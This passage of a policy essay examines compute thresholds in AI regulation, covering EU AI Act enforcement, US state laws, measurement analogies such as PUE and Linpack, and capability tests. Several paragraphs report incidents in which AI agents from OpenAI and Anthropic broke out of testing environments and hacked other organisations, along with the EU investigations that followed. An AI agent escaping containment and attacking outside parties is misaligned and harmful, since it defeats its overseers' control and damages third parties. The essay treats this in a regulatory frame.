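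A rule can also make someone responsible for another company's compute figure. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, describes a US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese technology companies, in effect since January 2025. The rule prohibits certain transactions involving AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10²⁴ for systems trained mainly on biological sequences, and requires investors to report others above 10²³. An American investor has to ask the Chinese company how much compute it used for training and has little means of checking the answer. Liability therefore depends on what the investor knew or could have found out with reasonable effort, so an investor who made proper enquiries and received a false answer should not be liable.

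### How the EU has used its powers

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, require changes, order a model's withdrawal from the market and impose fines. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission cannot yet enforce the duties for older models such as Llama 3.1 405B.

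The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and post-release monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data. According to Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, companies with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about the stricter duties. The compute threshold may therefore already have affected which questions a company received.

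The Commission's next steps followed incidents in the summer, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and hacked other organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. In October the Commission asked both companies for information. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

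Nobody has reported a case about whether a declared compute figure was correct. But the investigation of the escaped agents may affect when the duties tied to the threshold begin. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run and require notification before release. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If a court read that exclusion broadly, a developer could train a model far above 10²⁵ FLOP and have no duties until release. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission may instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

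The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines. It entered into force on 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand access to a model's parameters, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, and can require the developer to switch off any logs that would reveal what the evaluators did. It can appoint outside experts after considering any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Before the Commission imposes a fine, the developer can see the evidence and has at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings.

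These evaluation powers are better suited to finding out what a model can do than how much compute went into it, since a finished model's files contain no record of its training and the computers that host it may not be the ones that trained it. The Commission would learn more about the compute total by requesting training records. If a developer answered falsely, the Commission could fine it for the false answer without proving that the model exceeded the threshold.

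The AI Office also has new ways to learn that a compute figure is wrong. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous reporting tool for people who work with a developer. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer through a separate channel. The complaints tool for the general public does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Office can also consult a scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

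Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He argues that an order to stop using a system until its provider can prove compliance could hurt more than a fine.

### Penalties and ways to change the number

The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that is $1.5 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office put its penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A large company might treat a single American fine as a small addition to the cost of training a frontier model, and would probably worry more about bad publicity or a dispute with the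 state.

The Commission can change the EU threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators through a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. This is much faster than passing a new law.

The Commission can change the counting rule even more easily, by revising its guidelines. In the earlier example, private synthetic data accounts for a quarter of the 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the Commission stopped counting such data, a developer with that mixture could use a third more computation before reaching the threshold. This would have the same effect for that developer as raising the threshold to 1.33 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Parliament and the governments would have no formal chance to object.

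California's Department of Technology must assess the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027, taking account of technical developments, scientific literature and "widely accepted national and international standards", according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn. The department can recommend a new threshold, but only the legislature can adopt it. New York's governor said a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would publish yearly reports, which could serve a similar purpose. Changing a threshold through the legislature is slower than the European procedure, but it gives developers more warning and lets elected representatives decide who has to comply.

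### What energy meters and supercomputer rankings get right

Power usage effectiveness (PUE), a measure of energy overhead, is fairly easy to check. It is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. If a site uses 13 gigawatt-hours in a year and its computers use 10, its PUE is 1.3. Both numbers come from meters, the electricity company has its own record of the total, and measuring over a whole year evens out the effects of weather.

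Even so, the result depends on where the operator puts the second meter. If the site loses half a gigawatt-hour between its backup power system and the computers, a meter placed before that loss shows 10.5 gigawatt-hours, and the PUE falls to 1.24. The Green Grid, the industry group that popularised the measure, therefore defined several levels of PUE according to where the operator takes the reading. Two sites that measure at different points can still publish different figures, but a reader who knows the level can see why.

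A measure with a standard definition may still not capture what people care about. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity used by its computing equipment, which includes the fans inside servers. An operator that lets the building get warmer may therefore improve its PUE while those fans work harder. If the computing equipment's use rises from 10 to 10.5 gigawatt-hours and the site's total rises from 13 to 13.1, PUE falls from 1.3 to about 1.25 although the site uses more electricity.

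A computer's speed can be measured without relying on its datasheet. The TOP500 list, for example, ranks supercomputers by Linpack, a test in which the computer solves a large set of linear equations. The rules fix the number of operations at about ⅔ × n³ for n equations and require 64-bit precision. Solving 10 million equations takes about 6.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so a machine that finishes in ten minutes has averaged about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Anyone can check the answer by substituting it into the equations.

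A law that defined a large cluster by its achieved speed would have to name the test, because the same machine can get very different results on different tests. El Capitan, an American supercomputer that led the TOP500 list in 2025, achieved about 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on Linpack, or 63% of its theoretical peak. It achieved about a hundredth of that speed on another standard test, which makes the machine move much more data for each calculation. The law would also have to require owners to run the test, because participation in the TOP500 is voluntary. An owner that wanted to stay below a limit could still deliberately run the test badly.

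An oversubscription ratio could work in much the same way. An operator could split its machines into two halves, have every machine in one half send data at full speed to a partner in the other, and record how much arrives. If machines with 100 Gbit/s links each deliver 25 Gbit/s, the ratio is 4:1. A standard would have to specify how to choose the halves and partners, and whether all the equipment must be working. Operators should ideally run the test before the data centre opens, since it would disrupt customers later. With such a test, the 2023 executive order could have defined a cluster by each machine's guaranteed bandwidth, instead of leaving the meaning of 100 Gbit/s unclear.

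Repeating a large training run just to measure its compute would cost far too much, so measurement has to rely on a standard calculation and reliable records. As with Linpack, the standard could fix the number of operations for each common model design, so that recomputed activations and different estimates of utilisation would no longer change the result. As with PUE, it could label each total by what it includes, for example pre-training alone or pre-training with reinforcement learning and private synthetic data. An auditor would still have to confirm the number of tokens, which is harder than confirming the electricity use behind a PUE figure.

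### Who is writing the standards?

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reported that there was no agreed standard for measuring training compute at the time. California's review may therefore have few standards to draw on apart from the Commission's guidelines and the Frontier Model Forum's brief.

European standards bodies could fill part of the gap, but their standards concern a developer's duties, such as documentation and risk assessment, and do not directly determine which models exceed the threshold. Under the AI Act, a developer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding duties. The code of practice is a substitute until such standards exist, and if they are late or inadequate, the Commission can write common specifications.

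Article 53(5) of the Act lets the Commission adopt binding rules on how developers measure and calculate the figures in their technical documentation, including the computational resources used for training, so that the documentation is "comparable and verifiable". Binding rules would make it easier to prove that a figure is wrong. In 2025 the Commission chose non-binding guidelines instead, which are easier to revise while methods are changing quickly.

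Internationally, the draft by Calabria and colleagues would standardise a network ratio, but it has no formal status and does not cover training compute. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has concentrated on testing what models can do. According to CSIS, it has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. These tests may eventually give legislators a better measure than compute, but they do not help a developer calculate its total compute.

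### One counting rule for everyone

A common counting rule would save developers work and make companies easier to compare, but a mistake in the rule would do more harm. For example, a developer that stays below the EU threshold by publishing its synthetic data might still fall under other laws today, but a common rule would give it the same exemption everywhere.

Legislators would also change the reach of their own laws by adopting another jurisdiction's counting rule. If California started explicitly counting private synthetic data, some models would cross 10²⁶ operations even though the legislature had never decided to include them. Governments could avoid most of these problems by agreeing on which activities developers must record, while each chooses which of those activities to count. Developers would have to keep more detailed records, but only one set.

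### A rough first filter

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues, as Heim and Koessler do, that compute should serve only as a first filter, and adds that regulators need a way to update the threshold. If a developer that exceeds the threshold files a form and the regulator then reviews the model, a 30% error in the compute estimate does little harm. Executive Order 14110 came close to this, since it mainly required reports.

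The EU's threshold has larger consequences. When a model crosses it, the developer immediately takes on all the duties for systemic-risk models, before anyone has examined the model, and risks a fine for not complying. A company whose model is just above the threshold can reasonably ask for more precision than a rough filter offers. The Commission could reduce the problem by requiring only notification at first for models slightly above the threshold, though the Act as written does not seem to allow this.

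A rough filter can also miss dangerous models. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn give the example of Griffin, an experimental Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as ordinary transformers after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. For models of the same size, that means less than about a sixth of the compute. A design with the same advantage could therefore match a transformer trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP while staying below the EU threshold. The Commission could still designate such a model as having systemic risk.

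They also worry that developers will stop training at the threshold and release models that are more biased or more error-prone. This would matter mainly for developers that had planned to use several times that much compute.

The law-journal article suggests that even where no threshold exists, courts could use compute as evidence of whether a company should have foreseen harm. In a negligence case, a judge might expect a developer that trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP to anticipate dangers that a student with a small model could not. The exact total would rarely matter, because the judge would weigh it alongside everything else the company knew.

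### Judging the company or the model's abilities

Revenue is easy to audit, but it is a poor indicator of how dangerous a model is, and it can be out of date. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a laboratory whose sales rose from $100 million to $5 billion during 2026 would not count as a large developer until January 2027.

Spending on AI research, the other financial test in Anthropic's proposal, needs its own counting rule. A company that uses the same chips for experiments and for customers has to divide the chips' cost between those uses, and engineers who improve a product may also be doing research. Accountants can check that a company applied its method consistently, but the law would still have to specify which methods are acceptable. Foreign companies may also refuse to disclose their accounts.

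Legislators can instead regulate how people use AI. Colorado's 2024 law covered systems that make or substantially influence important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. This approach works much better against discrimination than against cyberattacks, because a criminal who misuses a general-purpose model will not register the use.

Capability tests come closest to measuring what most frontier AI laws are meant to control. When he vetoed SB 1047, California's governor objected that small specialised models could be as dangerous as large ones. A capability test could cover both. President Trump's June 2026 executive order uses a classified benchmark to help decide which models it covers. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model specifically for the test, but it also stops them from working out in advance whether the order covers their models. This is tolerable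 in a voluntary scheme, but if failing a secret test led to a fine, the developer would need a way to see and challenge the result.

The government can also restrict individual models by name. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the government used export controls to block access by non-US citizens to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Officials did not need a compute total to do this, but other companies could not tell from the decision which of their own models might be restricted next.

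Timing is a harder problem for capability tests. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents attacked outside organisations during testing, so duties based on the results would have started too late to require precautions for those tests. A regulator could use the developer's early compute estimate to require secure test environments in advance, then base any further duties on the test results.
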